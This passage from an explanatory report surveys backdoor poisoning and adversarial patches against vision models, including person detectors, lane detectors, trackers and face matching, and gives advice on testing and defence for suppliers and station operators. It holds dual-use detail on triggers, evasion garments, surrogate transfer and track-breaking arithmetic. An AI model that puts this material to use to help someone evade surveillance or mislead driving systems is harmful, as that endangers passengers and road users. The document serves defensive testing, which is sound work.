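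The 19 videos are a better guide to the size of the test than the number of frames, because neighbouring frames are almost identical at 60 frames a second. The researchers filmed with a phone, and the people were at most about ten metres away. In one 14-second outdoor video, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 96.9% of frames, but the detector still found the wearer in about 26 frames, which may be enough for a tracker to start a track or for software to raise an alarm. The backdoor stopped working when the wearer turned around and the print was out of view.

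Attackers can correct some of these weaknesses with little extra data. When Ma and colleagues added 50 poisoned images taken in poor light and at longer distances, the attack's average success rate on YOLOv3 rose from 86% to 98%. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that the T-shirt researchers later explored attacks with correct labels too, but describes research on detector backdoors as still at an early stage.

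### Backdoors in driving software

A lane model outputs lines rather than named objects, so Han and colleagues measured the angle between the predicted and true directions of travel. Their trigger was a particular arrangement of traffic cones. With 20 of 3,626 training images wrongly labelled (about 0.6%), the cones turned the predicted direction by 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the model, compared with only 1 to 3 degrees in untampered models. The resizing attack, which used correct-looking labels, produced errors of 21 to 35 degrees.

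These figures come from sets of 50 test images. The researchers also drove two vehicles. One of them, a small unmanned vehicle, turned left on a right-hand bend and hit roadside trees. They present the drives as demonstrations and give no success rate for them.

Cones in a fixed arrangement look different depending on the angle of approach and the weather. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to respond to shapeless brown marks, like mud on the road or lens, under varied light and weather. They report an average attack success rate 25.15% higher than the earlier attacks they compared. Defenders also have a better chance of noticing such a broad trigger, because ordinary dirt may set it off. If a new model loses the lane when the lens is slightly muddy and the previous version did not, the supplier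 should check the training data as well as the lens.

Researchers have since planted backdoors in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text or actions. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as the trigger. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with triggers in the language of the instructions. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, its attack on the driving model DriveVLM-Large succeeded 90% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of zero. That share is close to the 3% in the T-shirt experiment but more than four times the 0.6% that was enough to mislead the lane models, so it is unclear from these figures whether vision-language models are harder to poison.

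### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a supplier tests a backdoored detector on 10,000 images, and five of them happen to contain the trigger. If 95% of those five fail, the backdoor adds 4.75 errors on average, and accuracy falls by about 0.05 percentage points. Chance alone moves the result more than that. For a model that is right 94% of the time, the standard error of a test on 10,000 images is

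√(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points

This is five times the effect of the backdoor. Most test sets would contain no triggered images, so the backdoor would not change measured accuracy.

The defender does not know what the trigger is and cannot test every possibility, since it could be a garment, an accessory, a mark on the road or a combination of objects. A test using the right trigger would find the fault immediately, because the model would fail on about 95 of every 100 triggered images.

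### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction tries to work out the trigger from the model itself. For each class, a program searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different pictures to that class. In a clean model, every class should need a fairly large change. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the program has probably found a shortcut that someone trained into the model.

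Searching a model for a backdoor trigger depends on guesses about the trigger's size, shape and effect. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version of this method, searches class by class, so it does not apply to a lane model that outputs lines rather than classes. For face recognition, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) proposes a two-stage search. The program first finds a raw pattern that might activate the backdoor, then looks through a collection of realistic objects for ones that could do the same, including combinations such as sunglasses with a hat. The search needs no poisoned images, which suits an operator who has only the finished model.

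*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the detector tests described here. The researchers trained 216 backdoored and 72 clean detectors, half of them YOLOv5 and half Faster R-CNN. Each backdoor affected the whole scene when the trigger appeared. They compared their own method, DistScan, with ODSCAN, which reconstructs triggers, and MIA, which looks for disagreement between the two stages of a detector like Faster R-CNN.

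| Effect of the backdoor | Caught by ODSCAN | Caught by MIA (two-stage detectors only) | Caught by DistScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False objects appear | 0 of 72 | 0 of 36 | 68 of 72 |
| Objects disappear | 0 of 72 | 24 of 36 | 70 of 72 |
| Objects change class | 0 of 72 | 31 of 36 | 66 of 72 |

ODSCAN failed completely, but the test was hard for it. It assumes that a trigger is small and of one solid colour, and that it turns one class into another, and neither was true of these backdoors. In its best result, on backdoors that change an object's class, MIA wrongly flagged 15 of 36 clean models. DistScan wrongly flagged one clean model.

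### Comparing a model's raw predictions with its training data

DistScan does not look for the trigger. A detector first produces a large number of overlapping candidate boxes, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. Wang and colleagues found that in a clean model, the mix of classes among these raw candidates roughly follows the mix in the training set. In a backdoored model the mix shifts, even on images without the trigger. DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

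JS = ½ Σ b ln(b/m) + ½ Σ r ln(r/m), with m = (b + r)/2

Here b is a class's share of the raw predictions, r is its share of the training set, and the sums run over all classes. Suppose a training set contains 60% people, 30% cars and 10% signs. If a clean model's raw predictions are 58% people, 31% cars and 11% signs, the divergence is about 0.0002. If a backdoored model's raw predictions are 45% people, 30% cars and 25% signs, the divergence is about 0.022, about 90 times larger. DistScan flags a model when the divergence is above a threshold.

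DistScan caught 204 of the 216 backdoored models, but this is a best case because, in the main test, the researchers set every method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. A buyer with one suspect model and no labelled examples cannot do this. DistScan was also very sensitive to another setting, the confidence score below which it ignores a raw prediction. Raising this cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced DistScan's accuracy from 95% to 68% for Faster R-CNN on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs. Guessing would give 50%.

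Another test used 360 models, with other attacks and newer detectors. Wang and colleagues scored each method by how often it would rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. DistScan averaged 0.87, MIA 0.73 and ODSCAN 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. DistScan is therefore useful for choosing which models to investigate, but a model that passes could still be backdoored. It also relies on the supplier for the true class counts, and the supplier could give false ones.

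### Looking for poisoned images through the trained model

A supplier that still has the training set can use the trained model to search it for tampered images. Activation clustering records the numbers inside the network, called activations, as the model processes each training image. It then splits the images under each label into two groups, putting images with similar activations together. The model may classify ordinary stop signs and stickered signs falsely labeled "stop" the same way for different reasons, which would put them in different groups. A small, compact group is suspicious, and a person can inspect it.

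The method suits classifiers, which give each image one label. In the T-shirt attack, the person wearing the shirt has no bounding box in the poisoned training data and so no label, which leaves nothing obvious to group. Rare but untampered images can also form a small group, so the method is better for choosing images to review than for deleting them automatically.

Abad and colleagues tested two methods related to activation clustering on image classifiers, though not activation clustering itself. Spectral Signatures, which removes images with unusual activations, often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working. After incompatibility clustering, which looks for groups of training images that do not fit together, a *BadNets*-style trigger still succeeded on 93.8% of images in one set of tests.

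Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in all, with 16 defences. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Metasift removed the backdoor and left a usable model. Metasift tries to pick out a clean part of the training set before training begins. With it, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of images, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, a set of much smaller pictures, Metasift reduced accuracy to below 10% when the triggers were hard to find.

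The same researchers reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images. Only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. A supplier who quotes a high detection rate should be able to say which images, type of model and attacker it applies to. A rate measured on classifiers is weak evidence of how well the defence would work on the station's detector.

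### Removing a backdoor

Pruning deletes parts of the network that are hardly active on clean images, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. *BadNets* offers some support for this, since Gu and his co-authors found groups of units in their sign detector that became active only when the sticker was present. Fine-pruning follows pruning with training on clean images to restore lost accuracy.

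When Han and colleagues tried fine-pruning on a lane model, removing a small number of units left the backdoor in place. Removing more units worsened the model's performance on both clean and triggered images. The same units probably helped to find lanes and to respond to the trigger cones, in which case pruning could not separate the two functions.

Retraining a suspect model on trusted images is simpler, but it often weakens a backdoor without removing it. *BadNets* retrained the final layers of a backdoored model for American traffic signs on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean images but only 61.6% of images with the sticker. For a model without a backdoor, retrained the same way, the sticker reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

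Ma and colleagues retrained a backdoored CenterNet to recognise two more kinds of object, adjusting all its layers in the second half of the training. The share of frames in which the shirt hid its wearer fell from 99% to 79% on average, and to 53% in the video with the largest drop. They expected longer retraining to reduce this share further but did not test that. A model adapted from a pretrained one of unknown source can therefore pass every ordinary test and still contain much of the original backdoor.

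The most reliable remedy is to retrain from scratch without the suspect images or the suspect pretrained model. This is expensive and possible only if the supplier knows which images came from the suspect source. A supplier with good records can remove one contractor's work and keep the rest. It can also go back to an earlier version of the model while the new one is being trained, if the earlier version was not trained on the same images.

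An operator who buys a finished model usually lacks the training set, class counts and raw predictions that these checks need, but can ask for them in the purchase contract. The operator can also test for the triggers that would do the most harm. Ma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that ignores everyone in a particular company's uniform. A station operator can ask staff to walk the same route in ordinary clothes, in uniform and in high-visibility jackets, and compare how often the detector finds them. A poor result with the jackets could come from sabotage or from too few pictures of them in the training data, but the supplier would have to correct the fault in either case.

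## How a physical pattern misleads an image model

An attacker needs access to the training data or the model to plant a backdoor, but not to use an adversarial example. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that ordinary training on clean images leaves in the model, so a printed sheet can mislead the model even if the supplier's data passed every check.

### How small changes add up

A very simple model could give each picture a single score by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, called a weight, and adding up the results. A higher score indicates greater confidence that the picture contains a pedestrian. In this example, the picture has 50,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

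An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every other pixel by 0.02. That is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture, which few people would notice. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all the changes push the same way:

shift = 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 10

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.0002 × √50,000, or 0.04. The attack shifts it more than 200 times as far because its changes are coordinated. If the score starts at 3 and the model converts scores to confidence with the usual logistic formula, its confidence falls from 95% to about 0.1%.

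In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule that the shift in the model's output equals the change per pixel times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. An attacker can therefore cause a larger shift in a larger picture without changing each pixel any more. When the researchers tried this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Those pictures have only 784 pixels, and the attack changed each pixel by 0.25, which is easily visible.

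A patch changes far fewer pixels, but by much more. If it covers 2% of the example picture, or 1,000 pixels, and moves each by 0.5, the shift is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5

The score falls from 3 to −2, and the confidence to about 12%. The patch is visible, but a passer-by may take it for a sticker or a printed shirt. Patches of this size also work on real networks. Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, tested the classifier Inception-V3 on photographs with 2% patches added. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label with at least 0.9 confidence on 73% of the images, averaged over 14 target labels.

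A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel. For any given picture, though, an attacker with the model can work out whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture, moving uphill instead of downhill:

new pixel = old pixel + ε × sign of the slope

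Here ε is the size of the change, and the sign is +1 or −1. Goodfellow and his colleagues changed a photograph's pixels by no more than the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store, and GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave the photograph a different label. Later methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the slopes after each one.

### The attacker's objective

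Most of these attacks are versions of one optimisation problem, which Yan and Yin (2025) set out in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. In the notation used here, it is:

choose δ to maximise L( f(x + δ), y ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The original picture is x, and δ is the list of changes to its pixels. The model f produces an output for the altered picture, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the correct answer y. The limit ε keeps these changes small.

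This version is untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer and minimises the loss for that answer instead. Making a model read a stop sign as a speed limit is targeted, and is usually harder than the untargeted attack of making the sign unreadable. Against a detector, a hiding attack lowers the confidence scores of the boxes around a real person, and an appearing attack raises the score of a box where there is nobody.

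For a patch, the attacker drops the limit on each pixel and restricts the area instead:

altered picture = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, so the pattern p replaces the picture only within the mask.

A pattern calculated for one photograph is of little use on a concourse or a road, because the attacker can't predict the exact pixels the camera will record. The attacker therefore averages the loss over many pictures to find one pattern that works on most of them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single faint pattern laid over the whole picture could make a network misclassify most natural images, and that the same pattern also worked on other networks. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) applied the idea to a printed patch that an attacker can place in any scene. Even a small patch could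 make a classifier report the object the attacker chose and ignore the rest of the scene.

### Getting through the printer and the camera

Changes calculated for an image file rarely survive in the physical world. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and two prints of the same file may differ. Light and shadow change the brightness of the whole pattern. The sensor adds noise, and image processing and compression then remove fine detail. A change of 0.02 per pixel can easily disappear in this process. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Outline of Deception* that a physical attack therefore needs much larger changes than a digital one.

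Distance weakens a pattern in two ways. At twice the distance, the same patch covers a quarter as many pixels, so in the linear example the shift it causes drops from 5 to 1.25. Neighbouring light and dark details also merge into a single grey pixel, which removes any effect that depended on the contrast between them.

Attackers compensate by including these distortions in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the method, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker first decides which viewpoints, distances, lighting conditions and printing errors the pattern is likely to meet. A program then simulates random combinations of them and improves the pattern's average result:

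choose x′ to maximise: average of log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × average distance between t(x′) and t(x)

Here x′ is the altered picture or surface, t is one simulated set of conditions, and P is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's target label under those conditions. The second term penalizes x′ for looking different from the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The logarithm makes the program prefer patterns that work from every viewpoint over patterns that work very well from some and fail from others. Suppose one pattern gives the target label probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.01 from three viewpoints, and another gives 0.60 from all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.63, but the program would choose the second because its average logarithm is higher, at −0.51 compared with −1.57.

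Athalye and colleagues tested the method in simulation and then on printed objects, in each case with full knowledge of the classifier, Inception-V3.

| Test | Views given the attacker's target label |
|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, 1,000 simulated views of each | 96.4% on average |
| 200 simulated solid objects, 100 views of each | 83.4% on average |
| 3D-printed turtle, 100 photographs, target "rifle" | 82% |
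| 3D-printed baseball, 100 photographs, target "espresso" | 59% |

The classifier named the turtle correctly in 2 of the 100 photographs and the baseball in 10. It named unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. These results show that a physical object can mislead a classifier from many angles, but they come from two objects and a model that could assign only one label to each photograph. A station's detector detects people anywhere in the frame, and its tracker can recover after the detector fails in a few frames.

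Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally needs larger changes to work over a wider range of conditions, which tends to make it more conspicuous. An attacker who knows that a CCTV camera is fixed above a ticket gate can design for a narrow range of distances and angles. A pattern on a road sign has to work at changing distances as the car approaches, unless the attacker needs to mislead the model in only a few frames.

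The simulated conditions therefore matter as much as the success rate when judging a published attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that physical results are highly sensitive to the camera and the distance. A pattern that worked with a phone at two metres may fail on a ceiling camera at ten, perhaps because it was designed for the phone.

### Attacking through a surrogate

All these calculations need the model's slopes, which an outsider does not have. The outsider can instead run them on a surrogate model and use the finished pattern unchanged on the real system. Another approach is to query the real system repeatedly and adjust the pattern based on its output. This is difficult at the station because a passenger never learns her match score. It is easier for a car owner if the dashboard shows which sign the car has recognized.

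In the linear example, an attack can lose much of its effect when it is transferred from the surrogate to the target. Suppose both models have weights of magnitude 0.01, but the signs of the weights agree on only 75% of the pixels. Three-quarters of the changes then push the target's score in the intended direction and one-quarter push it back, so the shift falls from 10 to 5. With 60% agreement it falls to 2, and with 50% to zero. An imperfect surrogate can therefore still work if the signs of its slopes match the target's more often than chance. An attacker can compensate for weak agreement with a larger or stronger pattern.

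An attack designed against one model can work very well against others with the same design and training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks of one design on the same handwritten digits, varying only the random choices made during training, and combined their answers. The group's error rate was 91.1% under an attack designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% under an attack designed against just one. Attacks designed against an ordinary network caused errors on only 19.6% of images when the target had been trained on adversarial examples, a defence covered in a later section.

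### Shared datasets, public models and the flower patches

Large labelled datasets are expensive, so many developers train on the same public ones or start from a pretrained model that anyone can download. An attacker can download the same model and study it as a surrogate. If a supplier has adapted that model to recognise passengers, the adapted version probably still uses many of the same features. Networks that start from different models are also likely to learn similar features if they are trained on the same pictures.

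Doan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used public networks trained on ImageNet, a common starting point for developers. They trained an image generator on 945 pictures of flowers, then searched its output for flowers that would mislead a network. They called these flowers TnTs, for universal naturalistic adversarial patches. Most of the 250 people surveyed thought the flowers looked natural.

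The researchers, who had full knowledge of the networks, created their patches using only 100 photographs. They then tested four patches on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and the networks gave the attacker's chosen label 94% to 95% of the time. The patches covered 10% to 20% of each image, but covering part of the picture does not explain the result, because random flowers of similar size raised the error rate only from 22% to about 25% in a test on 100 images.

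To measure transfer, the researchers made a patch using each of six networks and tested it on the other five. They counted any wrong label as a success. The last column shows the average of their published results.

| Patch made on | Accuracy of that network | Success on that network | Range on the other five | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet50 | 78.5% | 97% | 63–78% | 72% |
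| Inception V3 | 77.5% | 91% | 46–80% | 60% |
| MnasNet | 73.5% | 87% | 47–74% | 60% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 91% | 38–70% | 51% |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 80% | 45–64% | 54% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.1% | 99% | 36–51% | 45% |

More accurate networks generally made better surrogates. SqueezeNet, the least accurate, was the easiest to attack directly, but its patch transferred worst.

The transfer rates overstate how often a patch made on one network fools another, because they appear to include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. SqueezeNet gets about 42% of ordinary images wrong, so much of the 64% to 80% success rate against it comes from errors it would make without a patch. Against WideResNet50, the most accurate target, patches from the other five networks succeeded on 36% to 47% of images, compared with about 25% for a random flower. The difference is real at the upper end of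 that range, but even there the rate is far below the 97% for a patch made on WideResNet50 itself. Each rate comes from 100 images, so its standard error is about five percentage points.

All six networks were also trained on the same dataset and used the same list of labels. The test therefore shows that a patch can transfer between network designs when the training data are the same. It cannot show how much the transfer depends on the shared data, because it included no networks trained on other pictures.

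The study's face-recognition test is closer to how companies reuse models. Doan and colleagues adapted a public face model to recognise a set of public figures. In digital images, a flower in the corner made the adapted model identify other people as Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. The printed patches, for faces and for everyday objects, produced the chosen label in more than 90% of video frames. But the researchers designed the face patch using the adapted model, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker with only the public model could do the same, which is the question that matters most to a supplier.

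### Transfer to an unknown product

A commercial system may differ from every public surrogate. The supplier may have trained it on private footage with its own labels, and the system may preprocess images differently. Ji and colleagues describe transferring attacks from a surrogate as inefficient and unreliable, which is one reason researchers developed attacks that query the target.

Their own results are more optimistic. They designed patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them, and report success rates of up to 90% and excellent transfer between models. They tested four sign-reading network designs on images from one dataset. For printed patches photographed at different distances and angles, they claim only some transfer. As in the TnT study, these are research models with shared data, so the results are weak evidence about a finished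 product. A later section covers tests on commercial sign readers, which are better evidence.

A low transfer rate protects some systems more than others. Suppose each new pattern has an independent 5% chance of working on a particular car. An attacker who owns the same model of car and tests 60 patterns on it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The passenger at the station cannot test patterns on the real system, so with the same 5% chance she will probably fail. The threat model should therefore state whether the attacker can test patterns on the product.

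Transfer also affects the risk scores for the station and the car. Assessors should be wary of cutting the knowledge score from 11 to 0 just because a product started from a public model, since later training may have changed it substantially. A score of 5, for partial knowledge, is a reasonable starting point. The supplier can then check that score by having a security tester design patterns on the public model and measure how often they work on the finished product.

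### Why models have this weakness

According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), early explanations treated adversarial examples as rare pockets scattered throughout the space of correctly classified images. That makes it hard to explain transfer, where an image that fools one model also fools another, because two separately trained models would have to contain the same tiny pockets.

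Goodfellow and his colleagues instead blamed near-linear behaviour. Developers build networks largely from linear parts because these are easy to train, so small changes add up much as they do in the worked example. When the researchers moved an image steadily in the harmful direction, the wrong answers formed a broad, continuous region. They also compared a deep network with two simpler models, one linear and one non-linear, on altered digits that both the deep network and the simpler model misread. The linear model gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the non-linear model did so 54.3% of the time.

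*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that the assumption behind this explanation is not strictly true. It would require an image and its altered version to lie in a region where the network acts as a single linear function. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic can still be a useful approximation, because an attack works as long as most of the slopes keep the same sign between the original image and the altered one.

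*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a second explanation, based on the training data. It defines a feature as any number that a model can calculate from an image. A feature is useful if, on average, it agrees with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. Images contain many features that are useful but not robust, such as faint textures that people never notice. Ordinary training rewards a model for using these features because they improve its accuracy.

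The main experiment tested whether such features carry real information. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a trained network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labelled ones with good accuracy. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, so they contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

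In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an attack-resistant model. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack. When they repeated the process with the features used by an ordinary model, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on its training data as well as its design.

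This explanation fits well with the transfer of attacks between models, because models trained on similar data would learn the same fragile features. It is also compatible with the linear account, which describes how many small changes combine but offers less explanation of why separate models respond to the same ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and uses this finding to make targeted attacks that transfer well.

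Other researchers doubt that the fragile features are so important. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general descriptions of images from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves accept that there may be other causes, and cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without using such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of model weights. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no explanation was widely accepted.

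When a supplier retrains a model, a pattern that exploits a weakness specific to the old weights will probably stop working. A pattern that exploits features in the training data may still work on the new version, and on a competitor's model trained on the same pictures. Suppliers should keep the patterns that fooled earlier versions and test every new version against them.

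## Testing CCTV detection, tracking and face matching

Running a saved pattern through a new model takes minutes but tests only the model. To find out whether the station's system would miss a passenger, lose track of her or confuse her with someone else, the operator has to send volunteers past the installed cameras and compare the software's output with what the volunteers did.

### Planning the test

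The operator first identifies the failure that would do the most harm, because that failure determines what counts as a trial and how to score it.

| Failure | One trial | Score by frame | Score by track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | One walk through the camera's view | Share of frames with no box around the walker | Share of walks that start no track or raise no alarm |
| False alarm | One hour with the suspect object in view | False boxes per 1,000 frames | False tracks or alarms per hour |
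| Swapped identity | One meeting of two walkers | Share of frames in which each walker has the right identity | Share of meetings after which a track follows the wrong person |

To test whether a garment causes the detector to miss people, the operator has volunteers walk the same route in plain clothes, in the suspect garment and in a control garment with a random print of similar size and colours. Without the control, the operator can't tell whether the suspect garment's specific pattern caused the miss or whether any busy print covering that much of the body would have done the same.

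Distance, angle, camera, light and clothing all affect the result, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three distances, four angles, two cameras, two lighting conditions and three outfits make 144 combinations. But a single walk covers many distances and angles, and two cameras can film it at once. If the testers log the walker's position, they need only six sets of walks, one for each outfit in each lighting condition. At 20 walks per set, the total is 120.

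Twenty walks give a rough estimate of how often the system misses the walker. If it misses 10 of 20, the standard error is 11 percentage points. If it never misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Ten volunteers walking twice each are better than one walking 20 times, because a garment's effect may depend on the wearer's build or gait.

*AdvSerial* (2026) used realistic camera positions, three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors, so that the cameras looked steeply down at people. The researchers tested different postures in both settings, and outdoors they also varied the distance and turned the wearer through a full circle. They counted a detection as failed if it had the wrong label, a confidence score of 0.5 or less, or too little overlap with the true box. The overlap rule would exaggerate the problem for an operator, since a badly placed box can still raise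 an alarm.

In their survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange such tests in five stages: digital images, short-range trials with a printed or worn pattern, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal cameras. Most papers cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five. The researchers also warn that many apparent improvements in defence disappear when the camera, scale or garment changes.

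### Printed patches and garments

Attacks can nearly disable a detector in digital tests, but they are much less effective in tests with people and cameras. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), an earlier survey, describes a digital test in which a patch that could sit anywhere in the picture reduced a YOLO detector's score on the standard accuracy measure from 65.7% to 0.02%.

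In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body to avoid detection by YOLOv2. They had full access to the model. They measured recall, the share of people the detector finds, and treated the detector's own boxes on unaltered photographs as the truth, so recall without a patch was 100% by definition. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87%, and the best designed patch reduced it to 26%. Covering part of the body with noise therefore accounts for 13 of the 74 points lost.

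In those tests, a program pasted the patch into photographs. A printed version generally worked in the researchers' video, but they give no success rate. The person had to hold the patch in the right position, and it worked poorly against a different detector, Faster R-CNN. Another of their patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector tended to report a teddy bear instead of a person. An alarm that responds only to people would then miss an intruder, but a tracker that follows every kind of object might not.

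Clothing is harder to design for because it folds and turns with the body. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports tests on videos of moving people in printed shirts. Outdoors, the paper's design evaded detection 47% of the time, compared with 17% for an earlier patch printed on the same style of shirt. With people and places not used in creating the design, it succeeded 48% of the time against Faster R-CNN and 59% against YOLOv2. All the physical results were around 10% below the digital ones. A 59% success rate across video frames still leaves about 12 detections a second at 30 frames a second.

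A pattern on the chest also stops working when the wearer turns. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call the resulting drops in success catastrophic. They covered whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses with a repeating pattern, so that some of it would face the camera from any side, and report that these garments fooled detectors from several angles. *VFACamou* (2026) still describes most physical attacks as designed for rigid objects and poorly suited to people, whose appearance changes with pose, clothing and viewpoint. A test route should therefore include a turn and a stretch with the walker's back to the camera.

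### From missed frames to lost tracks

Suppose the station's tracker drops a track only after 30 missed frames in a row, or one second of video at 30 frames a second. If the detector misses the wearer in 90% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses her throughout a given run of 30 frames is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

If it misses her in 99% of frames, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

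These figures are for a single second. Such a run of misses could begin at many points while a passenger is in view for ten seconds, so the chance that the tracker loses her at some point is higher. There is also a rule for starting a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting in which the tracker needs six detections in a row before it accepts a new object, which filters out stray false boxes. The table shows the results of applying both rules to 300 frames, assuming misses are independent.

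| Frames missed | A given run of 30 frames all missed | 30 misses in a row somewhere in 300 frames | Six detections in a row somewhere in 300 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 8 million | 91% |
| 90% | 4% | 75% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 74% | over 99% | practically zero |

A garment that hides its wearer in half of all frames, roughly what the printed T-shirts achieved, would almost never break an existing track and would usually fail to prevent a new one. If the garment hid its wearer in 90% of frames, the tracker would probably lose a passenger it was already following. If she wore the garment from the moment she came into view, the tracker would probably never start following her.

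In practice, a detector's misses are correlated. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, angle and light, so a pattern that hides its wearer from the detector in one frame usually does so in the next. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) shows that a person's distance, angle and height, and the ambient light, affect a detector's confidence even when the person wears no pattern. A fixed camera can therefore also have areas where it detects everyone poorly.

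Suppose the detector misses 99% of frames while the wearer faces the camera, which she does for eight of the ten seconds, and 54% after she turns. The overall miss rate is still 90%. But for a 30-frame run that falls entirely before or after the turn, the chance of missing her throughout is now

0.8 × 0.99³⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54³⁰ ≈ 0.59

When misses cluster, the chance of breaking an existing track is 59% instead of 4%. Clustering also makes it harder to stay hidden, because detections cluster too. In the two seconds after she turns, the chance of six detections in a row is about 26%, compared with 0.03% over the full ten seconds when misses are independent.

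Jia and colleagues used a tracker that drops a track after 60 consecutive missed frames, and concluded that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate above 98%. If misses are independent, a 98% rate gives only a 30% chance that the detector misses all 60 frames in a given run. When misses cluster, a lower overall rate can be enough, so operators should measure the longest run of misses in each walk rather than calculate it from the average miss rate.

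The tracker may also use detections that a frame-by-frame test ignores. ByteTrack, a common research tracker, separates high-scoring boxes from low-scoring ones and tries to match both to existing tracks. A garment that lowers a person's score from 0.85 to 0.35 hides the wearer from a detector with a threshold of 0.5, but ByteTrack might still follow her.

### Swapped identities

A track can also continue on the wrong object. Jia and colleagues showed this in 20 clips of driving video by erasing an object's box and adding a false one slightly to the side. The tracker then followed the false box away from the real object. The attack took two to three frames on average. With three altered frames it worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object worked at most 25% of the time. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) applied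 a similar idea to pedestrians whose paths cross. Both teams altered the video digitally, so their results apply most directly to an intruder who controls the feed.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PapMOT*, used a printed board instead. Its pattern makes the detector draw a false box that largely overlaps the real person's box, and the tracker may then give her identity to the false one. They scored this with an identity obfuscation rate:

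rate = identity switches / (frames in the video / frames in each attacked run)

If the attacker works in runs of 30 frames, a 600-frame video allows 20 switches by this count, so 16 switches give a rate of 80%.

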